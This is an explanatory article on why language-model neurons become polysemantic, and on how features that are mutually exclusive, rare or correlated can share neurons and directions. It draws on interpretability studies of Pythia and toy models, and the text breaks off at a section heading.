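# Neuron reuse across mutually exclusive contexts such as languages, codebases and document genres

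## Neurons, features and three senses of "mutually exclusive"

Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M, a small language model from the research group EleutherAI, activates on the phrase "prime factors", on the fragment "International Coven", and on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) recorded its activations across 10 billion tokens of text, and 16 of the 20 strongest were on the German fragment.

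Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a trained network compute, call such a neuron polysemantic. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is based on how text is distributed. A phrase from number theory and a piece of a German word never end at the same place and seldom appear in the same passage, so a network can use one neuron for both with little interference. Does this kind of exclusivity explain why polysemantic neurons exist? And does it let a network of a given size hold more features than it could if they occurred independently? The answers depend on what "mutually exclusive" means, because the phrase covers relations that differ considerably when quantified.

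### The MLP layer and its neurons

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every token position has a vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to in turn. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately, and they hold about two thirds of the parameters in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

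Leaving out a normalisation step, an MLP layer does the following to the vector h at one position:

a = σ(W_in h + b_in)

h_new = h + W_out a + b_out

W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, b_in and b_out are learned constants called biases, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The simplest choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Pythia uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. A neuron is one element of a. It computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, adds its bias and passes the total through σ. The layer then multiplies the result by the neuron's column of W_out, which is a fixed vector, and adds the product to the stream. A neuron with a strongly negative bias stays near zero until the weighted sum is large, so it works like a detector with a threshold. Pythia 70M has 2,048 neurons in each of its 6 layers, and the largest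 model in the study, with 6.9 billion parameters, has 16,384 in each of its 32 layers.

Some researchers call any coordinate of any vector in a network a neuron, while others use the word only for the direct outputs of σ. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains the reason for the narrower usage with word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens. If you apply an invertible linear map to every embedding and undo it just before the next set of weights, the model computes exactly what it did before, but every coordinate now holds something different. There is therefore no point in asking what a particular coordinate of an embedding stands for.

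An elementwise nonlinearity removes that freedom. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the rotation changes the result, the axes along which σ acts differ from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Features may line up with these axes, but they are not guaranteed to.

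In the early layers of Pythia 1B, the neuron axes do seem to matter. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to detect two-word phrases from a single number, and the best single neurons did better than the best of a set of random combinations of neurons. Lists of a neuron's strongest activations are much weaker evidence. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found coherent-looking patterns for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. Such lists can also mislead in the opposite way. A reader of the top 20 examples for the neuron in Pythia 70M would take it for a detector of a few German words.

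### Features, and neurons that have several

Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" for a property of the input that most humans would recognise, such as "this text is French" or "this token completes the phrase *social security*", though they acknowledge that the field has not settled on a definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with one that does not depend on human recognition, under which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. The human-recognisable sense is easier to test because researchers can label text with it, but the property that drives a neuron may differ slightly from every available label.

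In the usual picture, a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and a layer's activation vector is roughly the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by that feature's strength. People often confuse three terms that apply to different objects in this picture.

A neuron is polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it activates for only one. A feature has a distributed representation if its direction combines several neurons instead of lying along a single one. A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions cannot all be at right angles. One can therefore establish polysemanticity by studying a single neuron, while a claim of superposition requires finding more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues also require, for superposition, that some decoder can recover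 each feature's value to a stated accuracy. Without that condition, a layer that had scrambled its features beyond recovery would count.

A layer can have some of these properties without the others. Shi and colleagues take two features aligned with two neuron axes and rotate them by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, and each feature spreads over both neurons, but nothing is in superposition because there are only two feature directions and they are still at right angles. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. That layer is in superposition, with 200 features on 100 neurons, although no feature spreads over several neurons. Superposition in an MLP layer always produces polysemantic neurons, because there are more features than neurons.

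*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a calculation in which a polysemantic neuron has neither of the other properties. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features each determine a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network predicts perfectly on a quarter of inputs and guesses among three tokens on the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for both. The network has not stored an extra feature, however, because nothing downstream can distinguish A from B. When one neuron responds to two exclusive features, the network may be storing both, or it may have merged them and lost the distinction.

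Most attempts to label neurons in language models suggest that few have a single clear meaning. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations capturing more than half the variance for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or under 2%. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, a person who scored neurons for interpretability without knowing their origin gave the median neuron zero. One neuron in that model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for explaining neurons in open-source models, is still based on the premise that many of them are polysemantic. However, a neuron without a good short explanation need not be polysemantic, since it might respond to one feature that is hard to put into words.

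A neuron counts as polysemantic only if the things that activate it are unrelated. A neuron that activates for knives, forks and spoons is a cutlery neuron. Gurnee and colleagues call such a neuron faceted and reserve "polysemantic" for one that activates for, say, dice and poetry. One way to tell the two apart is to cluster the texts that activate the neuron and check whether the clusters share a meaning. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, describes another test for an image-recognition neuron that activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If the neuron responded to a shared quality such as sleekness, the images that activate it strongly should include snakes and ferrets, but experiments of this kind found only cats and cars.

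Such tests are not always conclusive. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete. Most of the neurons they found responded to everything about the sport, and the ice hockey neuron looked more like a Canada neuron. The post *polysemanticity is a misnomer*, based on exploring GPT-2 XL, goes further and reports mostly neurons that follow one somewhat abstract concept with many different instances in text.

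The dispute is hard to avoid for neurons shared between languages. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to a mixture of non-English languages. It could be several mutually exclusive features sharing a neuron, or a single feature, "this is not English", with many instances. Its activations alone don't determine which reading is right. If later layers treat Russian and Korean differently when it fires, that supports the first reading, though those layers may be using other neurons to distinguish the languages.

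### Three relations between features

Take two features A and B and check at every token position whether each is active. P(A) is the share of positions where A is active, and P(A and B) is the share where both are. For independent features P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B), and the departure from that value is the lift:

lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) P(B))

Independent features have a lift of 1. A lift above 1 means the features are active together more often than they would be if independent, and a lift below 1 means they are anti-correlated. A lift of 0 means they are never active at the same position. Lift times P(B) is the probability that B is active at a position where A is active.

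Logical exclusivity at a token position is the strictest sense of "mutually exclusive". The bigrams (two-token sequences) "social security" and "prime factors" cannot both end on the same token in any corpus, because a position has only one current token and one token before it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion bigrams, and exactly one of them ends at each position after the first. The same is true of sequences of n tokens (n-grams) for any fixed n. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that language is full of sets of mutually exclusive possibilities. In their examples, if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it is not Bob, and if the sum of two digits is 5, it is no other number.

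Statistical exclusivity concerns contexts. A context is a property that most tokens of a passage share, such as their language, programming language or genre. French prose and Go code rarely mix, but some French programmers write French comments in Go files. Bricken and colleagues call languages "essentially mutually exclusive", where "essentially" allows for such exceptions.

Independent features seldom occur together if each is rare. For example, if mentions of beekeeping and Lisbon are independent, they still hardly ever coincide, because each is uncommon. When two independent features each occur with probability p, they occur together with probability p², which falls much faster than p as the features become rarer.

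The numbers below are invented for illustration, at a plausible scale.

| Relation | Features | P(A) | P(B) | P(A)P(B) | P(A and B) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical exclusivity | "social security" and "prime factors", each ending at this token | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0000000001 | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical exclusivity | French prose and Go code | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 | 0.01 |
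| Rarity under independence | beekeeping and Lisbon | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 |

The French and Go features are active together a hundred times less often than independence predicts, while the beekeeping and Lisbon features are active together exactly as often as it predicts. Yet in a billion tokens, French and Go co-occur 2,000 times, and beekeeping and Lisbon 1,000 times. Lift measures how often two features co-occur relative to independence, rather than their absolute frequency of co-occurrence. The difference matters when two features share a neuron. The error from both being active at once (simultaneous interference) depends on P(A and B), while the error from mistaking one for the other when only one is active (alternating interference) depends on how often each occurs.

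Counting co-occurrences cannot always tell the relations apart either. If two independent bigram-like features each occur once in 100,000 tokens, we would expect them to co-occur once in 10 billion tokens, the size of Gurnee and colleagues' larger sample. Finding no co-occurrence in that sample would therefore be almost no evidence that they are exclusive. "Social security" and "prime factors" cannot co-occur by definition, so there is no need to count.

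Most features in a large mutually exclusive set must also be rare. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so in a set of a thousand, the average feature is active on at most one token in a thousand. By contrast, any number of independent features can be common. A researcher who finds that features in a large exclusive set share neurons therefore has to ask whether exclusivity or rarity explains the sharing.

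Huang and Hahn built an artificial data set that separates mutual exclusivity from sparsity. It has 40 features in two groups of 20. Each group has no active feature with probability 0.25, and otherwise has exactly one, chosen at random. Every feature is therefore equally sparse, with a probability of 0.75/20 = 0.0375 of being active. Two features from the same group are never active together, so their lift is 0. Two from different groups are active together with probability 0.0375², about 0.0014, so their lift is 1. Huang and Hahn use this contrast to argue that exclusivity could be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. Elhage and colleagues had earlier used sets of the same form, with at most one active member, and called them anticorrelated feature sets.

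Most theory covers the third row of the table. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, note that studies of superposition have mainly assumed sparse and uncorrelated features, which means a lift of 1 for every pair. In real text, some pairs have a lift far above 1 and others far below it.

### The unit of counting

All of these figures count token positions. Passages or whole documents can give a different verdict on the same text.

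Imagine a corpus of 1,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each. Fifty documents are German prose, 50 are Python code, and 850 are English prose. The other 50 are programming tutorials in German, each with ten passages of 100 tokens: four of German, four of Python, and two that are half German and half Python. Every token is either prose or code.

| Unit | P(German) | P(Python) | P(both) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
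| Token | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.56 |
| Document | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 |

German and Python are mutually exclusive by token, but they occur together slightly more often than chance by passage and much more often by document. The result also depends on the corpus. Removing the 850 English documents lowers the lift by document from 5 to 0.75, because P(A)P(B) grows faster than P(A and B) when both features become common. A claim that two contexts are mutually exclusive therefore needs to specify the unit and the corpus.

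The token is the natural unit for judging whether features that share a neuron are mutually exclusive, because an MLP layer computes activations separately at each position. But attention can carry the information that a document contains Python to a position in the middle of a German sentence, where the features "this word is German" and "this document contains code" are active together. Similarly, the phrases "social security" and "prime factors" cannot both end on the same token, but a later token can hold the information that both have appeared.

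Some experiments analyze whole sequences rather than single tokens. To find neurons for languages and programming languages, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over a sequence and trained classifiers on the averages. An average over French text cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to French from one that responds only to French nouns, so they later recorded activations token by token.

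### Mixed text

Two contexts most often occur together when a Python file contains an English comment. If "Python" means "this token is in a Python file", the comment is both Python and English, so the contexts are not exclusive. If it means "this token is part of the program", the comment is only English and the contexts are still exclusive. Many of the code neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found do not fire inside comments, so trained networks often seem to fit the second definition. Their data, however, was labelled by file. They skipped the first 50 tokens of each sequence to avoid licence notices and similar boilerplate, and their classifiers did worst on HTML and XML, where a file can be largely plain text.

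A French name in an English sentence is the opposite case. The passage would be labelled English, but the French neuron still fires, as it does on other tokens strongly linked to France. Its feature is thus somewhat broader than "this text is French" and occurs with English more often than whole-text labels suggest. Lift computed from labels measures how exclusive the labels are. The features the network relies on may overlap more, as here, or less, as with the comments.

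The token "die" is an English verb, an English noun for a small cube, and a German article. The features "English *die*" and "German *die*" are mutually exclusive at a position, except in puns, because each occurrence belongs to one language. But they share their most obvious evidence, the token itself, so a neuron that responds only to the current token will fire for both. One could fairly call this neuron monosemantic, since it detects the string "die". It counts as polysemantic only if the English and German words are treated as separate features. Bricken and colleagues point to a similar overlap in "fr", which is an abbreviation for French and a common fragment of base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In such cases, exclusivity lets features share a neuron with little interference only if the network can infer the language or format from the surrounding text.

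N-grams exclude each other only when they have the same length. The token "pressure" completes both "high blood pressure" and "blood pressure", so the features for the two phrases are active together whenever the longer one occurs. Their lift is 1/P("blood pressure"), or 100,000 if the bigram ends at one token in 100,000. A useful set of phrases would include different lengths. Counting only the longest known phrase that ends at each position would make the set exclusive again, but a network need not divide up phrases that way. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, including "blood pressure". For each compound they collected 2,000 short sequences ending in the two words and stated no condition on the word before, so a neuron found by that search may respond to the bigram in general or mainly to the longer phrase.

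## Why features that never occur together can share a neuron cheaply

Features that overlap inside a network cause errors, and the size of those errors depends on how often the features are active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues studied these errors in a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network compresses a list of feature values into a shorter list, then approximately reconstructs the original. Its middle layer has no nonlinearity, so the features in it share directions rather than neurons, but the errors caused by sharing are easiest to see there.

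### A model with more features than dimensions

The input is a vector x with n entries, one for each feature. An entry is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model computes

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and m is smaller than n. Its i-th column, W_i, is the direction that represents feature i in h. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error over all inputs, with a weight I_i for the importance of each feature:

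L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

Suppose that only feature i is active, with a value of 1. The output for any other feature j is then ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j). It should be 0, and anything above 0 is interference. Without the ReLU, any overlap between two directions adds error, whether the dot product is positive or negative, and representing more than m features never reduces the loss. With the ReLU, a negative dot product adds no error, because the output is 0 anyway. A small positive one adds none either if the bias is negative enough to cancel it. For example, if two vectors have a cosine of 0.2 and a squared length of 1.25 each, and both biases are −0.25, the active feature's output is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1 and the inactive feature's output is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

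Sharing a neuron works perfectly only when one feature is active at a time. Elhage and colleagues split the loss into separate terms for inputs with zero active features, one, two and so on. As S, the probability that a given feature is inactive, approaches 1, the terms for zero and one dominate, which is why sparse features can overlap. If all the features are mutually exclusive, the terms for two or more are zero for any value of S.

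The smallest case has two features and one dimension. With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, the features point in opposite directions. If only one feature is active, the model recovers it perfectly, because h is positive for the first and negative for the second. If both are active at full strength, h is 1 − 1 = 0 and both outputs are 0, so the model recovers neither.

When both features are active, with values drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the squared error in this arrangement averages 1/3. If the features are equally important, independent and each active with probability p, the average error over all inputs is therefore p²/3. Storing only one of them and always guessing the average value of the other gives an average error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the error is about 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without it. If the two features are never active together,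 sharing causes no error.

### Features that always or never occur together

Elhage and colleagues also trained small models on features that were not independent. In a correlated set, one random draw decides whether all the features are active or all are zero, though their values still vary separately. The members of an anti-correlated set are mutually exclusive. Training produced these arrangements:

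| Features | Dimensions | Within each set | Arrangement of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sets of 2 | 2 | always active together | at right angles |
| 2 sets of 2 | 2 | never active together | in opposite directions |
| 3 sets of 2 | 2 | always active together | side by side |
| 2 sets of 10 | 10 | always active together | nearly at right angles |

A plane has room for four features as two pairs of opposite directions, so the only choice is which features to pair. Features in opposite directions cancel when both are active. Correlated features would cancel every time they occurred together, so each goes opposite a feature from the other correlated pair. Mutually exclusive features go opposite each other because they are never active together.

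Six features in a plane cannot all be kept from interfering with their correlated partners. Training therefore places the partners next to each other in a hexagon, where each raises the other's output. This interference does less harm than cancellation because both outputs should be positive. According to Elhage and colleagues, six independent features would not form this hexagon.

When a model has no room left to represent two correlated features separately, it merges them. It keeps one direction for their sum and drops their difference, as would principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps only the directions along which data vary most. In a test with three correlated pairs, all the pairs stayed separate when they were active on no more than about 5% of inputs. One pair merged at rates between about 5% and 15%, two at 15% to 20%, and all three from about 25%.

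Within each set, these experiments tested only pairs of features that always or never occur together, and Elhage and colleagues say they are far from a comprehensive theory of such cases. Real pairs such as French prose and Go code have a low but nonzero lift, and these models don't show how low it has to be before the opposite arrangement prevails.

### Alternating and simultaneous interference

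Gurnee and colleagues explain that when two on-off features A and B have overlapping directions, a network can remove interference more easily if only one is on (alternating interference) than if both are on (simultaneous interference). When both are on, the network has to distinguish the pair from cases such as A being on at twice its usual strength.

Suppose that both directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3. The network reads feature A by taking the dot product of h with A's direction. A ReLU with a bias of −0.3, followed by division by 0.7, then gives the following outputs:

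| Features on | Correct output for A | Dot product | ReLU(dot product − 0.3) / 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1.3 | 1.43 |

The ReLU removes the alternating interference completely, because it only has to separate high values from low ones. Removing the simultaneous interference as well would require an output that rises between 0.3 and 1 and then stays level from 1 to 1.3. A ReLU has a single bend, so once its output starts to rise, it keeps rising. GELU has much the same shape and the same limitation. A second ReLU could subtract the excess, but the network would need an extra unit for each feature.

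If features A and B are independent and each is on with probability p, exactly one of them is on with probability 2p(1 − p), and both are on with probability p². At p = 0.1, exactly one is on at 18% of positions and both are on at 1%. At p = 0.001, exactly one is on at about 2,000 positions in a million, and both are on at one in a million.

The benefit of representing a feature is also roughly proportional to p, since a feature is mainly useful where it is active. Making features rarer therefore barely changes the balance between benefit and alternating interference, but it shrinks simultaneous interference relative to both. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, rarer independent features did overlap more. Gurnee and colleagues infer that simultaneous interference largely determines whether features share directions. Mutually exclusive features have no simultaneous interference, however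 common they are. They alternate slightly more often than independent features, 2p of the time rather than 2p(1 − p), but the ReLU can handle the resulting interference.

Mutual exclusivity removes only negligible interference between two rare features, but it matters more when many features overlap. If feature A overlaps with 1,000 independent features that are each on with probability 0.001, at least one of them is on in 63% of the cases where A is on. If all 1,001 features are mutually exclusive, this never happens. A network with independent features can also limit interference by letting each feature overlap noticeably with only a few others, as the toy models often did.

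### Many features on a circle

Gurnee and colleagues show in an appendix that, in principle, two dimensions are enough to store any number of mutually exclusive on-off features and recover them without error.

Place the features at equal distances around a circle of radius α. If feature i is on, the input to the output unit for feature j is

α² cos(2π(i − j)/n) + b

This should equal 1 when j = i, and it should be 0 or less for every other feature. The neighbours of i on the circle come closest to a false alarm, so it is enough to bring them to exactly 0. That gives two conditions:

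α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n))

b = −α² cos(2π/n) = 1 − α²

| n | α² | Radius α | Bias b | b × α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.45 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 5.24 | 2.29 | −4.24 | −9.69 |
| 100 | 507 | 22.5 | −506 | −11,386 |
| 1,000 | 50,661 | 225 | −50,660 | −11.4 million |

The last column gives the product of bias and weight norm, which Gurnee and colleagues later measured in trained models as a possible sign of superposition. They print it as cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1), but that expression equals b alone. The correct product is −cos(2π/n) / (1 − cos(2π/n))^(3/2). It also falls steadily as n grows, so their reason for expecting large weights and strongly negative biases still holds.

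Neighbouring points on the circle are √2 apart for every n, the same distance as between two unit vectors at right angles, so the circle grows as n increases. A larger circle requires more numerical precision. With 100 features, the unit for the active feature computes 506.8 − 505.8 = 1, and a 0.2% error in the length of h can reduce this result to zero. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, neighbouring values in this range are 2 apart, so 506.8 and 505.8 both round to 506.

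The construction also fails if two features are on at once. With five features numbered around the circle, turning on features 1 and 3 gives both an output of 0 instead of 1, while feature 2, which is off, gets 0.45. With 100 features, turning on two neighbours gives each an output of about 507, and 32 features that are off also get positive outputs.

The arrangement depends just as much on the features being either on or off. With n features on the circle, a feature with a strength below cos(2π/n) produces no output. That threshold is 0.31 for five features and 0.998 for a hundred, so with a hundred, even a feature at 99% of full strength is lost. Elhage and colleagues used features that could take any value between 0 and 1, and their models rarely fitted more than five into two dimensions. They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets, by dividing its squared length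 by the summed squares of all the features' projections onto its direction. For independent features in a model with 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at values such as 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, whereas each of 100 features on the circle gets 1/50.

Trained models have come closer to the circle on memorization tasks. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) studied toy models that memorize their training examples, which are mutually exclusive because each input is exactly one example. Gurnee and colleagues describe these models as packing far more than five features into two dimensions with little loss of performance. They add that the comparison with Elhage and colleagues' results is confounded, because the memorized features differ in being both binary and mutually exclusive. The arithmetic of the circle suggests that such tight packing required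 both properties.

This affects languages and document genres. A bigram such as "social security" is either present or absent, and a neuron can clearly separate the two cases using two tokens. Whether a text is in French can depend on many small pieces of evidence. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model may therefore represent "this text is French" more like a probability, which would make it harder to store in superposition than an n-gram, even though French and German are almost as mutually exclusive as two bigrams.

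### From shared directions to shared neurons

The circle shows how a network can store features but not how neurons can compute them, because the two shared dimensions have no nonlinearity and the output layer has a separate ReLU for every feature. Gurnee and colleagues therefore present the circle as a model of the residual stream, which carries features from the earlier layers that compute them to the later layers that use them.

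The trick of opposite directions does not even carry over to a single neuron. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is positive when only the first feature is active, but it is zero when only the second is, just as it is when neither is. With several neurons, however, exclusive features can share. Here is an invented example with four neurons and six on-off features. Each feature turns on a different pair of neurons, and four neurons form exactly six pairs, so every neuron responds to three features. A later unit can recover a feature by adding its two neurons and subtracting 1:

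ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

If the feature for neurons 1 and 2 is on, the unit for that pair outputs ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The unit for neurons 1 and 3 outputs ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, and the other four also output 0. All four neurons are polysemantic, yet the network loses no information as long as only one feature is on. If the feature for neurons 1 and 2 and the feature for neurons 3 and 4 are both on, all four neurons are active and all six units output 1.

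Polysemantic neurons can form even when features are not mutually exclusive. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle layer of their toy model, which makes its coordinates neurons, and trained it with ten independent features and five neurons. For each model they displayed, they trained 1,000 and chose the one with the lowest loss. As the features became sparser, neurons went from representing one feature to representing several, and some models contained neurons of both types.

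However, that model doesn't need the middle ReLU, and training tends to bypass it. If the neurons have biases, for example, the biases become positive and keep the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which does require the ReLU, and found that a layer can do this for features in superposition. A neuron that detects "social security" also computes something new, from one token and the token before it. Gurnee and colleagues expect more interference in this kind of computation than in storage, because the nonlinearity acts on all the overlapping features together, and they say its effects are not fully understood.

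### When features that do occur together overlap

Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between features that are active together can be useful, though so far it has seemed like something for a network to avoid or at best tolerate. They trained a model of the same form, x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), on the statistics of real text. From WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each input was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones marking which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The model had to compress each of about 1.6 million such inputs through a much narrower layer and then reconstruct it.

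In the trained models, words that occur together often had similar directions. To see why this can help, write out the output for word i before the ReLU:

‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i

The sum in the middle is the interference from the other words. If the words that overlap with word i tend to appear with it, their contributions push the output towards the right answer, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference. In the extreme case, two words always appear together and share one dimension with a weight of 1/√2 each. Each word then supplies half of its own output and half of its partner's, so both outputs are exactly 1. In Elhage and colleagues' work, merging correlated features lost information because the features' values varied separately, whereas here a word is either present or absent.

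Opposite directions suit mutually exclusive features because their dot product is negative. The presence of one feature therefore counts as evidence against the other, which is correct because the two never occur together.

Constructive interference also needs smaller weights. In the example, the squared weights add up to 1, while two separate directions of length 1 would need 2. If a model gives each feature a direction of about unit length and relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, its total squared weight is about equal to the number of features. The best linear compression into m dimensions has a total of m. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, therefore makes constructive interference more likely, especially when the layer is narrow.

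Prieto and colleagues saw the effect of width in a small test with 12 artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model arranged the features in a circle, as a purely linear model did. With six to ten dimensions, it switched to pairs of opposite directions and used the ReLU to filter. At 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction. On the Wikipedia data, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the layer had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions unless training included weight decay.

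Given an input with only the word "Christmas", one model returned about 0.2 instead of 1. Other words in the passage, such as "December", improved the result in 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas". The model could barely recover "Beatles" or the surnames of the band's members on their own, but it captured more than half of their variance in real passages. The ReLU and a negative bias were still necessary, because a passage can mention related words without mentioning the Beatles.

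Most words still needed filtering despite constructive interference. For a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as represented if a decoder could explain at least half its variance. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. Even poorly recovered words sat among related ones, so a word's place in a sensible cluster did not guarantee that it was stored accurately.

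These results apply most directly to parts of a network that keep track of what a passage has mentioned so far. Prieto and colleagues recorded which words appear in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs, so "December" and "Christmas" are correlated in their data, even though the two words exclude each other at a single token position. They also found similar clusters in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list all the words that had appeared up to each position, which makes the features co-occur in the same way.

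Features can also have similar directions even if they don't tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to judge whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the data contained no correlations between cities. The task still led the network to learn vectors arranged like a map, and a linear readout trained on some cities could predict the coordinates of others.

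Features therefore don't have to be mutually exclusive to share a direction. They can overlap because they are rarely or never active together, or because each is good evidence for the other. In the second case, a neuron might respond to "December", "Christmas" and "snow", but it would look like a winter neuron, and few people would call it polysemantic. "Prime factors" is no evidence for the German fragment "Schönhe", so constructive interference doesn't explain why one neuron would respond to both. Rarity and exclusivity are still the more plausible explanations for such unrelated mixtures.

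## Early-layer neurons that respond to many unrelated word sequences

Phrases of several tokens are good candidates for sharing neurons because each one is rare, two different phrases of the same length never end at the same position in a text, and a language model has to recognise very many of them. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia models for neurons that detect such phrases and reported what they believed to be the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

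### Joining tokens into words and phrases

Tokens often don't match units of meaning. "Social security" is two tokens, but the phrase means something neither word means alone. Spacing and capital letters cause further splits. In Pythia, "Harvard" is one token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one. A model has to put these pieces back together before it can use what it has learned about Harvard or social security. Researchers call this step detokenization, and many think it is a main function of the early layers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to *Softmax Linear Units*, another 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues, which described neurons that respond to the split word "Libertarian".

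Detokenization needs both attention and MLP layers. At the token "security", an MLP layer has no access to "social" until an attention head has copied information about the previous token to that position. A neuron can then add the two pieces of evidence and apply a threshold:

ReLU(x + y − 1)

Here x is 1 if the previous token is "social", and y is 1 if the current token is "security". The result is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel, so the MLP in the first layer (layer 0) receives information only about the current token, and so neurons cannot detect phrases before layer 1.

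Kamoda and colleagues examined the attention half of this process in GPT-2, using only the weights of its first attention layer. They split each attention score into parts that depend on the two tokens, on their positions, or on both. When the current token is "iens", the token part is highest for "sap" (as in "sapiens") in two of the layer's twelve heads. For "tarian", one of those heads gives its highest score to "Liber". The position parts favour nearby tokens, whatever they are. Together, these parts direct attention to earlier pieces of the same word, which a phrase-detecting neuron needs. The analysis doesn't show how the phrases are divided among the neurons.

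There may well be more useful phrases than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of people's names, most of which take several tokens. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons, and they think it has probably learned about more people than that. Nobody has counted the names, but this plausibility argument explains why they expected to find superposition in the early layers.

### How a sparse probe finds neurons

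A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict a property of the input. A k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons. With k = 3, for example, it computes

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + c

from the activations a₁, a₂ and a₃ of three neurons, and it answers yes if the result is above zero. Training sets the weights w and the constant c. With k = 1, the probe is just a threshold on a single neuron.

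The hard part is choosing the neurons. A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 of them, which makes about 92 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues therefore started with a quick filter. They ran the model on labelled passages, recorded the activations after the GELU, and calculated for each neuron

s = (average activation on positive examples) − (average activation on negative examples)

They kept the 1,024 neurons with the highest s in each layer and compared several ways of choosing k from them. The simplest was to take the k neurons with the highest s. Another method trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, and repeated this until k were left. A third searched for the provably best set, but only among the top 50 neurons and for at most a minute. For every method, they then trained a new probe on the chosen neurons, giving the positive and negative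 classes equal total weight, and tested it on examples it had not seen.

They scored each probe by its F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's yes answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The neuron with the highest s scored 0.832 on average, almost the same as the exact search (0.831) and well above a random choice (0.573). These averages cover all the models and more than 100 features in the study, using the best layer for each.

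### The compound-word experiment

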